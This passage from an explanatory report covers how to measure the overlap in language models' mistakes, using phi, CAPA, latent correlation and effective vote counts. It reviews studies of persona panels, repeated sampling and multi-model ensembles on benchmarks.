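- Expected agreement: m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1), where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option.
- CAPA: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A for the first question and B for the second. Both models choose A each time, so both are right on the first question and wrong on the second, and error consistency is 1. Observed agreement in CAPA is 0.61 and expected agreement is about 0.51, which gives a score of 0.21.

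If a model's probabilities are not available, CAPA can assign a probability of 1 to the option the model chose. Calculated this way, the sceptic and the advocate score 0.22. They would score 0.31 if they had chosen the same option on all 8 questions they both got wrong, and 0.08 if they had done so on none of them. For questions with free-form answers, Goel and colleagues assume that independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer, so expected agreement is the product of the models' accuracies.

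A model can score below 1 against itself on the version that uses probabilities. On two-option questions, the score equals the phi between two samples from one prompt, so a model that is equally unsure about every question scores 0 against an exact copy of itself. That score is right for predicting how two samples will behave, but it doesn't show that the copies know different things.

### Latent correlation

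Li and Hai assume that each yes-or-no vote depends on an underlying score that follows a bell curve. They estimate the correlation between two members' scores that would produce the observed error rates and double-fault rate, which is called a tetrachoric correlation. For the sceptic and the advocate it is about 0.44, compared with a phi of 0.25.

Tetrachoric correlation has the advantage of depending less than phi does on how often the members are wrong. If their latent correlation stayed at 0.44 and their error rates fell from 20 per cent to 5, phi would drop from 0.25 to about 0.17, though the factors they share would be just as strong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses tetrachoric correlation for a similar reason, applying it to models' yes-or-no judgements of their own confidence. Two models may agree perfectly about which questions are hard, but the ordinary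 correlation between their answers can be very low if one answers yes much more readily than the other.

The disadvantage is that nobody observes the scores. Two error rates and a double-fault rate are just enough to fit the bell-curve model to one pair of members, so the fit can't test whether the model is true. Estimates also become unreliable when a member votes yes, or no, on nearly everything. One of the four combinations of votes then rarely or never occurs, so a single vote can push the estimate to an extreme. Li and Hai leave such pairs out of their averages, which therefore describe only the pairs whose votes vary enough to measure.

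### The effective number of votes

A panel of nine needs one figure for all 36 pairs. The usual choice comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing a whole household yields less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much less, and the same formula applies to votes:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × phi)

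*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the effective number of votes from the variance of an average. If each right-or-wrong record has variance v, the average of n independent records has variance v/n. Correlation adds phi × v to the variance of the sum for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which raises the variance of the average to v(1 + (n − 1) × phi)/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent records whose average would have that same variance, which is n/(1 + (n − 1) × phi). If phi differs between pairs, the derivation also works with its mean. It assumes, however, that all members have the same error variance. If they don't, the formula applies only after the errors are put on a common scale, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

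Nine votes with a mean phi of 0.391, the value Kohli measured on one set of questions, count as 2.18 independent votes. If phi is positive, the number of independent votes approaches 1/phi as the panel grows but never exceeds it, so at that phi a panel of any size counts as fewer than 2.6. The number reaches half of that limit at (1 − phi)/phi votes, which is fewer than two here. If phi is negative, a panel can count as more votes than it has members. A pair with a phi of −0.21 counts as about 2.5 votes, because each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

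Kohli also calculated the figure without using the mean, by dividing the number of members by the largest eigenvalue of the table of pairwise phis. That eigenvalue grows as the members' errors line up along one common pattern. This calculation gave 2.16, so the simple formula summarized that panel well.

The effective number of votes is exact for the variance of an average, but a majority vote is not an average. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, notes that the correlations between pairs do not fix the accuracy of even a three-member majority, because it also depends on how often all three are right together. For example, suppose each of three members is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, and each pair is wrong together on 8. Every phi is 0.25 and the effective number of votes is 2. The joint mistakes could still be arranged in either of these ways:

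| | Joint mistakes involve all three members | Joint mistakes involve only two members at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| Majority is right | 92% | 76% |
| At least one member is right | 92% | 100% |

The first panel makes fewer than half as many errors as a single member, while the second makes more errors than a single member. Zhang fills in the missing information by assuming that the members' shared chance of being right follows a beta distribution across questions. Under that assumption, the majority in this example would be right about 84 per cent of the time.

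The table also shows why the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong, is worth reporting separately. It is 8 per cent for the first panel and zero for the second, so the second panel would be better if a verifier, such as a test suite for computer code, could pick out a correct answer. Coverage is 100 per cent minus the co-failure rate.

Some changes raise the effective number of votes without making a large vote more accurate. In the 100-question test, nine samples are worth 1.9 effective votes at the lower temperature and about 4 at the higher one, but a vote with unlimited samples still scores 70 per cent. Bay and Yearick distinguish between these effects. The effective number of samples limits how precisely repeated sampling can estimate a model's accuracy, but not how accurate a large vote can become.

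### Varied wording and varied mistakes

Members of a panel can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. Developers may call a panel diverse for that reason, but they may also mean only that its members write differently or give different answers.

The channel count K* measures how differently the members write. Yang and colleagues, who proposed it, feed each member's full response to an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scale each list to length 1 and calculate the similarity of every pair, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. This produces a square table of similarities. They divide the table by the number of responses and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the variation is spread over separate directions. Then

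K* = 2^H, where H = −(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + … + λₙ log₂ λₙ)

K* is 1 if all the responses are effectively the same and n if they are all unrelated. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a K* of about 1.22.

K* needs no answer key, so a developer can calculate it for questions that nobody has answered yet. But the panel that wrongly named France as world champions would have a K* above 1, because its members supplied different details. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures differences in meaning whether or not those differences matter for the task, and that it depends on the embedding model. When they have an answer key, they also calculate K* separately for the members who are right and those who are wrong, because varied reasoning is more useful when it leads to a correct answer.

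Counting different final answers ignores differences of style, but it doesn't show whether any answer is right. If one persona says France won in 2022 and another says Germany did, they disagree but are both wrong. A persona told to contradict the others can also abandon correct answers, which lowers agreement and may even lower phi while making the panel worse.

### Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and rare errors

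Errors in the answer key can make members' mistakes look more correlated than they are, because members who give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question are all marked wrong together. Suppose 30 questions in 1,000 have a wrong key, and two members give the true answer to all 30. On the other 970, each member makes independent errors 5 per cent of the time. Their true errors are unrelated, but their measured phi is 0.36. The effect is smaller for less accurate members, because the key accounts for a smaller share of their apparent errors. If the two members were wrong on 20 per cent of the other questions, phi would be only 0.11.

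Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys by collecting 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions and finding those on which stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4, after weighing the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys. Land and Bikel also treat unanimous disagreement with the key as a warning sign. But a false belief common to all strong models would produce the same pattern, and a check that relies on strong models might not catch it. Deleting every question that the whole panel misses could therefore remove real shared mistakes along with apparent mistakes caused by wrong keys, and make phi too low.

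Some questions have no single right answer. Land and Bikel found questions with duplicate options and questions whose answers depend on a convention. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that some of the questions on which models disagreed most had published labels that were hard to defend or reject, so part of what looked like model error may have been error in the labels. Kohli's questions each had labels from 100 people, and the majority's choice was treated as correct. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, a model that chooses the minority's label is marked wrong. When several models interpret the question as the minority did, they are all marked wrong together, which raises phi. If the models split at random between the two labels, the question adds unrelated errors, which lowers phi.

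Even with a perfect answer key, high accuracy makes the measure unreliable because it leaves few errors to compare. Two members who are each wrong on 10 questions out of 1,000 have a phi of −0.01 if they share no mistakes, 0.09 if they share one and 0.19 if they share two, so a single question can change whether a panel looks independent. Klein and colleagues recommend repeatedly drawing new sets at random from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time to see how much it varies. In their simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95 per cent range was still about 0.2 wide after 400 questions. When accuracy was close to 100 per cent and there were few questions, the estimates also tended to be too low, because some of the redrawn sets contained no errors by one of the members.

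## How often personas on one model make the same mistakes

The baseline for a persona panel is the same model answering the same prompt again. Suppose the errors of a sceptic and an advocate have a phi of 0.5. If two answers from the sceptic alone have a phi of 0.9, replacing one of them with an answer from the advocate separates many of their mistakes. If the sceptic's own answers already have a phi of 0.5, the advocate adds no more than a second sample from the sceptic would. Studies of personas tend to leave this baseline out, so the comparison has to use results from different models and tasks.

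### Asking the same model again

Li and Hai gave 28 models 1,557 yes-or-no decisions of four kinds: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, whether a short program works, and whether an answer is true or only a popular misconception. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes.

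The latent correlation between samples from the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three samples lowered the loss by an average of only 0.001. The loss is the share of good items the panel rejects plus the share of bad items it accepts, with the second share weighted by how serious that mistake is. Li and Hai also tried requiring one, two or three votes for approval, depending on which mistake was more serious. Compared with a simple majority, this cut the loss by about 2 per cent for three samples of one model and by about 20 per cent for panels that included different models.

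The estimated latent correlation is 1.00 whenever one sample's mistakes are all shared by the other, so a median of 1.00 does not mean that the samples were identical. If one sample wrongly rejects 20 good claims out of 100, and another wrongly rejects only 18 of those 20, their latent correlation is 1.00 and their phi is 0.94.

The models in this test answered with a single word, so chance had little effect on their answers. A model that gives "approve" a probability of 95 per cent at temperature 1 gives it 98.5 per cent at 0.7, so three samples all approve about 96 per cent of the time. Longer answers vary more. When Li and Hai had five of the models reason step by step about 200 of the claims, the latent correlation between samples fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 0.98) on claims that the evidence did not support. One of the five models varied too little to measure.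 Personas usually write out their reasoning, so the fair baseline for them is probably below 1, but this check is too small to give a precise figure.

A model can repeatedly give the same answer and still be wrong. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the science questions, at least 40 of the 50 samples from the largest model agreed in 77 per cent of the results. That shared answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often and correct answers slightly more often.

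The students wrote their own prompts, so the results also show how often mistakes persist when the wording changes. For 28 per cent of the science questions, every student who asked the largest model got a confidently wrong result, meaning that at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed and at most 30 per cent were correct. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only two or three students on average ran each question, and Ding found that a few of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong key.

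GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length unless prompted to, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. But Ding also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model that reasons before it answers, by sampling it ten times on each of 48 science questions from the same set. On 88 per cent of the questions, at least eight of the ten samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 36 per cent of those cases.

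In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong samples agree only because each question makes the model favour one particular wrong answer. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gives each answer to a question, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the results with a run they had held back. For five open models that received the same prompt every time, the simulation reproduced all of the agreement among samples whose majority was wrong, as one would expect if samples are independent on any single question.

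Zhang and colleagues used Ding's data for GPT-4.1, where the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on the science questions and 59 to 78 per cent on the mathematics questions. The rest may arise because the students' prompts differed, with each favouring a different wrong answer to the same problem. The data cannot separate this effect from differences between the models. If the prompts are the explanation, rewording one can change which mistake a model makes without making its answer correct.

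### A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert

Ji measured phi for each pair of the three personas on GPT-5.5 Chat, using 1,950 items from six datasets. For each item, the panel judged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim or an answer. It judged every item six times, once for each possible speaking order. The last column of the table gives the effective number of votes, calculated from the mean of the three phis.

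| Dataset | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective votes out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| VitaminC (claims with small edits) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| RAGTruth (text generated from documents) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
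| Composed (four WiCE claims joined together) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.1 |

The advocate and the domain expert made largely the same mistakes on most of the datasets, even though the advocate was told to give claims the benefit of the doubt and the expert was told to check names and quantities. Any two members who agree decide the verdict, so this overlap matters more than the average suggests. On WiCE, the sceptic's mistakes differed most from those of the other two, but they could still outvote it.

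The 0.98 on the Composed dataset is weak evidence of how the personas reason, because the panel accepted fewer than 4 per cent of the supported claims there. Members that reject nearly every claim will all be wrong on the supported half and right on the other half, however they assess the evidence.

A low phi can also be misleading. Suppose a sceptic and an advocate rank 100 claims in the same order from most to least convincing, but the sceptic accepts the top 30 and the advocate accepts the top 60. Of the 50 claims that are supported, 28 are in the top 30, 17 in the next 30 and 5 in the last 40. The sceptic then makes 24 mistakes and the advocate 20, and they share only 7. Their phi is 0.13, although they differ only in how convincing a claim has to be before they accept it.

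Adding a third persona with the same ranking would make this panel no better than a single persona, because the majority vote would always match the member with the middle threshold. If the third persona accepts the top 45 claims, at least two of the three accept a claim exactly when it is in the top 45, so a developer could get the same verdicts from the third persona alone. Li and Hai reduce this problem by measuring good and bad items separately. Among the supported claims in the example, all 5 that the advocate rejects are also among the 22 that the sceptic rejects, which gives a latent correlation of 1.

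The sceptic's low phi on WiCE and SciFact could therefore come from separate insights, a stricter threshold or both. Ji does not report how often a single persona repeats its own mistakes, or whether the phi values use verdicts from before or after the personas read one another's arguments. Reading the arguments could have made the verdicts more alike.

Ji also used an automated search to rewrite the personas' prompts, then tested the original set and seven alternatives on 120 new items. The original prompts scored 53.3 per cent and the best alternative scored 59.2 per cent. Its sceptic prompt was new and warned against rejecting valid paraphrases, and it told the persona to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. The new panel corrected seven answers and introduced no new errors. The original panel had abstained on all seven items, which counted as wrong. The gain is not much larger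 than the 3.3-point difference between repeated runs of the original prompts, but there was also a gain on a second set of 120 items.

The best set of prompts missed 49 items, and the other seven sets missed all of them too, so no vote or other way of choosing among the eight panels' verdicts could have corrected them. However, in 40 of the 49, the panel rejected a supported claim, so a prompt telling it to accept every claim would correct all 40. That prompt would also make the panel accept every unsupported claim. The search did not find a prompt that distinguished more of the supported claims from the unsupported ones.

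The experiment cannot show whether a panel is better than one judge, because the single judge in the main comparison, GPT-5 mini, was a different model from the panel's. On VitaminC, the panel scored 8.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5 mini but 1.3 points lower than another single judge, a reasoning model. To isolate the effect of the panel, Ji would have needed a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge with the same evidence.

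### Thirty-one readers

Roles may matter more when a question leaves room for interpretation. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) used 31 personas to decide which of two stories is more similar to a third. Eighteen were defined by an interpretive framework or a professional approach, among them a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic and a data scientist. The other 13 were lay characters, such as a taxi driver, a nurse and a sixteenth-century pirate. Most of the prompts were one or two sentences long. Each persona judged 200 items ten times on each of three open models.

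Phi averaged 0.39 among the personas with a framework and 0.46 among the lay characters. These figures combine each persona's votes from all three models, so they do not apply to personas that share one set of weights. The table gives each model's results separately, with the gain from voting in percentage points.

| Model | Phi, framework | Phi, lay | Gain from voting, framework | Gain from voting, lay |
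|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.21 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| All three combined | 0.39 | 0.46 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

On every model, the personas with a framework made less correlated errors than the lay personas and gained more from voting. With all three models combined, however, the framework group's final accuracy was 76.0 per cent and the lay group's was 75.3, a difference of only one or two items out of 200. On Gemma, the lay group was slightly more accurate after voting because its members were more accurate before it.

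The phis also differ more between models than between the two kinds of persona. On gpt-oss-20b they were lowest, yet voting helped least in the framework group. A likely reason is that this model was less consistent. A persona gave its own most common answer in 72 per cent of its runs, compared with 92 per cent on Gemma, and individual verdicts were right only about 57 per cent of the time. Random variation lowers phi between personas, just as a higher temperature does, and voting can remove only the mistakes that this variation added. Upravitelev and colleagues did not run 31 copies of one plain prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain from voting came from the roles and how much from averaging out noise.

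Their results also show how easily coverage can look impressive. For at least 97 per cent of the items on each of the three models, at least one of the 31 personas chose the right story. Each item had only two options, so 31 coin tosses per item would have included the right answer even more often.

### Different strategies for the same problem

A developer can also tell each member to use a different method. Nitarach (2026, *Model Capability Dominates*) tried this in AIMO 3, a competition for open AI systems with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b eight times on each problem and took a vote, giving more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain of its words. The model could write and run code in every attempt.

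The original prompt instructed the model to explore, plan and check its work. Under one alternative, the model was to solve small cases first and look for a pattern. Under another, it was to work backwards from the constraints, and under another, to classify the problem and recall the standard techniques. Nitarach tried these prompts alone and in mixtures.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
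|---|---|
| Original prompt for all eight | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases for all eight | 37 |
| Working backwards for all eight | 39 |
| Classifying for all eight | 36 |

Each row except the original prompt's is a single run, and the original's scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.7. The mixtures might therefore be slightly better or worse than the original, but nothing suggests a large gain. Luck also affected the scores of another prompt, which told the model to write code first and scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34.

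Nitarach gives two explanations for the failure. The first is that each alternative prompt was weaker than the original, so every attempt that used one reduced accuracy. The scores fit this, though some of the differences are within the noise. The second is that sampling at a temperature of 1 had already made the attempts' mistakes independent, so there was no correlation for varied prompts to remove. Nitarach supports this with 19 estimates of the correlation, all negative.

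The second explanation fails because the formula behind the estimates gives the same result whatever the votes are. For each problem, it subtracts the square of the share of attempts that are right from the share of pairs in which both attempts are right. With N attempts, the resulting correlation is always −1/(N − 1), or −0.143 for eight. The correlation that limits how much voting helps appears only across problems, so an estimate made within a single problem cannot detect it.

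Mixing also failed to help at a temperature of 0.5, where the original prompt scored 38 and the equal mixture scored 36, again in single runs. Attempts from one prompt vary less at this temperature, so mixing should have had its best chance here if a lack of variety had been the problem.

According to an analysis by the organisers, 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b would include at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, six more than a vote among eight attempts solved on average. Some of that gap comes from the extra attempts. The rest comes from problems where a wrong answer was more common than the right one, and varying the strategy did not reverse this often enough to raise the score.

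### What a prompt can change

A prompt can change how readily a persona accepts a claim, as it did in Ji's seven corrected items. It can also change how the persona interprets the question, which details it checks and how it looks for an answer. Each of these changes can correct a mistake, provided the weights already contain what is needed to answer correctly.

In the story experiment on Gemma, the feminist literary critic was right 66.2 per cent of the time, while a persona described as a middling school student was right 74.5 per cent of the time. The critic paid attention to how the stories treat gender, but the correct answers usually depended on some other similarity. Upravitelev and colleagues found the same pattern among other personas with a different framework, which were right 42 per cent of the time when they mentioned "gender roles" and 66 per cent when they did not.

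It is debatable whether the critic was mistaken, since the human annotators often disagreed about the same stories. The role did change the model's answers, but it lowered phi partly by adding answers that didn't match the key. Across the framework group, the new readings were right just often enough to offset these mismatches.

As an example of attention, suppose a written solution multiplies 17 by 6 and gets 112. A model that has to give a one-word verdict on the whole solution may well approve it. A persona told to recompute every line has to write out the product, and will most likely write 102 and notice the difference. The model could already multiply, and the prompt made it do so where the error was. An accountant persona may help for the same reason, but the improvement comes from the instruction to recompute, which would help just as much without the accountant.

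In the GPT-4.1 experiment, some confident mistakes disappeared when the students told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step. The share of correct samples rose by about 7 percentage points on both the science and the mathematics questions. Among science answers on which at least 80 per cent of samples agreed, the share that was wrong fell from 39 to 28 per cent. The mistakes that disappeared came from answering too quickly, although they had looked like firm beliefs. Current reasoning models work through a problem without being told to, which may be why the strategies in AIMO 3 added so little.

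Varied instructions can also bring out a few answers that resampling misses. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) reports that varying the instructions gave a 2.6 per cent increase, over the best result from a single prompt, in the share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solved. A majority vote may not be able to use this gain in coverage.

### What a prompt cannot change

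No role can supply a fact that is missing from the weights, such as Argentina's World Cup win for the panel that named France. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether sampling more randomly helps models recall obscure facts. Across 1,094 questions and four open models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of answers with complete recall by less than half a percentage point. One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 15.8 per cent at 0 and 16.0 per cent at 1. The test varied only the temperature, so it does not rule out that a role might help a model recall a fact it has learned but seldom retrieves.

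A prompt can keep a persona from repeating the shared error, but the persona doesn't supply the missing fact. If the developer pastes a report of the 2022 final into the prompt, every persona can answer correctly, but so can a single plain sample, because the fact is in the report. If the prompt gives today's date and tells the sceptic to consider what might have happened since training ended, the sceptic may answer that France might no longer hold the title. This abstention is better than answering "France", and it would make the panel no longer unanimous, but the sceptic still can't name Argentina.

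A learned misconception is harder to identify, because other causes can produce the same pattern of answers. On two of the GPQA questions, the answer key listed B as correct, but every student who ran them found that the model chose C in all 50 samples, across different prompts and versions of GPT-4.1. The models may all have learned the same falsehood, but they may instead favour an option for its position in the list, or the key may be wrong.

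Ding tested the effect of option order by shuffling the options on 48 questions. The majority of samples from the largest GPT-4.1 model chose the same answer under every order on only 56 per cent of the questions, and for the mini version the figure was 35 per cent. Both models also avoided option D, whatever it contained. Much of the samples' agreement therefore depended on the order of the options. Personas that all see the same order share this bias, however different their characters are. Giving each persona its own order would at least stop them from sharing it, at no extra cost.

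A mistake that persists through reordering, rewording and step-by-step reasoning is more likely to be a misconception, but the weights may also contain the correction. A model that repeats a popular myth in casual conversation may reject it when playing a scientist who debunks myths, because its training data included both kinds of text. The prompt can then correct the mistake, and a panel of personas may benefit from including the debunker. Prompting cannot correct the mistake only if the model treats the falsehood as true in every role. No finite set of prompts can prove that, but many failed attempts make it more likely.

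### Varied opinions

Personas make a large difference to the opinions that a model expresses. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions about subjects such as AI ethics, religion and gender politics, with and without 20 personas. Another model extracted the opinions from each answer, and an embedding model measured how far apart they were in meaning. A single sentence giving the model an occupation, such as primary school teacher, widened the spread of opinions on all seven models. The increase was about two and a half times that from the best of four simpler methods, which included a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives.

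Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to a persona's occupation brought no consistent gain, and on some models it narrowed the range of opinions. Adding more personas helped more than adding detail to each one. When Yao divided the 20 personas at random into groups of five, between 59 and 82 per cent of the kinds of opinion in one group had no close match in another. Some of that is chance, since splitting the answers given without any persona into two halves also left about 30 per cent unmatched.

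These results don't measure mistakes, because Yao chose questions that have several reasonable answers and removed factual statements before measuring the spread. One question was why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. A teacher and a lorry driver can answer that differently without either being wrong, and a panel with both produces a fuller list of considerations. The same two personas could still make the same mistake, such as saying that France are the world champions. Someone who sees them disagree about politics might reasonably, but wrongly, expect them to have separate knowledge of football.

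### Asking one person twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Adding an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess, and adding one made three weeks later improved it about a third as much.

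A person's guess contains a steady bias and some random error. Averaging two guesses from the same person reduces the random error but leaves the bias, so averaging in another person's guess, which has a different bias, helps more. Waiting three weeks between guesses probably helps because people partly forget their first guess and think of different facts. A language model gains nothing from such a delay because its weights stay the same.

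In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig described a quicker way to get a different second guess. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and estimate again. Averaging this group's two estimates improved accuracy by about 4 per cent. The gain was close to zero for people who simply estimated again, and about 7 per cent when a person's first estimate was averaged with someone else's.

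Much like a sceptic's prompt, the instruction adds no information but leads the person to recall considerations that the first attempt left out. The results give some reason to expect that a well-chosen role can help more than plain resampling, though usually less than a member with separate knowledge.

The comparison is closest when a panel estimates numbers. If two guesses of a date err in opposite directions, their average can be closer to the truth than either, even if nobody on the panel knows the date. Votes on separate options can't be averaged this way. If Argentina won the World Cup but one persona says France and another says Germany, combining their answers can't produce the right one.

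## How often different models make the same mistakes

Large comparisons show that models from different companies share many mistakes, even though their weights differ. Their developers train them on much of the same internet data, turn them into assistants by similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output. A panel of these models might still have separate knowledge that personas on one model lack. Adding a second company's model may remove an error that comes from one company's training, but is less likely to remove an error on a question that is hard for every model.

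### The size of the overlap

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than random picking would produce.

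Even unrelated models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Comparing pairs of models is more informative, since all the models on a leaderboard answered the same questions. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22 per cent of the questions, and on 99.87 per cent of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but such close agreement suggests that one derives from the other or that both have a common source.

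Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, when both models were wrong, they agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture (the design of the network). On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

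Kohli expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. On 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between two models' errors (phi) was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The equivalent number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar sets, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot responses. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

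Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the result. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the count from 2.18 to 1.94. Kohli did not test personas and acknowledges that they might change the correlation more than these variations did.

Newer models' errors overlap about as much. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a mean phi of 0.46 among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mixture of fairly easy tests, and 0.38 on a harder one. Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A bell-curve statistical model like Li and Hai's, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicts 2.1 per cent. Averages over pairs can therefore understate how often every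 model in a group fails the same problem.

Seventeen problems is a small number, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form, would also make all 67 models fail the same problem. Grading programs can make large errors. Chen had to replace an earlier one that misjudged a wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

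Forecasts can make models look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If one forecaster answered 50 per cent to every question and another always answered 70 per cent, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because only the outcome would vary. The high correlations may therefore mainly reflect events that all three models failed to predict, as other forecasters might have too.

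### Are better models more alike?

Goel and colleagues tested whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. They measured similarity with CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. On both test sets, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend also appeared within individual subjects. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

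Better models may share more mistakes because they have learned the same things from the same text. They may also be better at ruling out implausible answers. A weak model that doesn't understand a question may pick any of the wrong options, whereas a stronger one is left with the most plausible of them. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in several languages, has results that fit this second explanation. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, their errors were spread almost evenly over three types of wrong option. In Japanese, they picked the least related options least often.

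Wrong answer keys could produce a similar trend, since they account for a growing share of models' apparent errors as the models improve.

It is unclear whether the trend has continued. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the seven votes counted as 1.93 independent votes, slightly fewer than the 2.09 expected at the full panel's mean phi. That fits the trend, but the difference is small. Chen's phi values for 2026 models are close to Kohli's for somewhat older models, but the two studies used different questions. The correlation has clearly not disappeared. Testing whether it is still rising would require giving older and newer models the same questions, with a carefully checked answer key.

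### Questions that are hard for everyone

Some questions are harder than others for every model, and this alone makes errors correlate, just as it does for repeated samples of one model. Kohli tried to remove this effect. Each sentence pair had labels from 100 people, so Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed. Kohli then measured each model's pattern of errors in each group and simulated nine models with those patterns voting independently. The simulated majority was right about 94 per cent of the time, and the real one 72 per cent. Differences in difficulty between the groups explained only 6.8 per cent of this gap. With ten groups, they explained 13.5 per cent, and at most about a third on any test set.

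This control accounts only for difficulty that shows up as human disagreement, and a sentence pair that people find clear may still be hard for language models. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people chose the same label, the nine models' votes still counted as only 2.67, so models evidently share some difficulties that people don't have.

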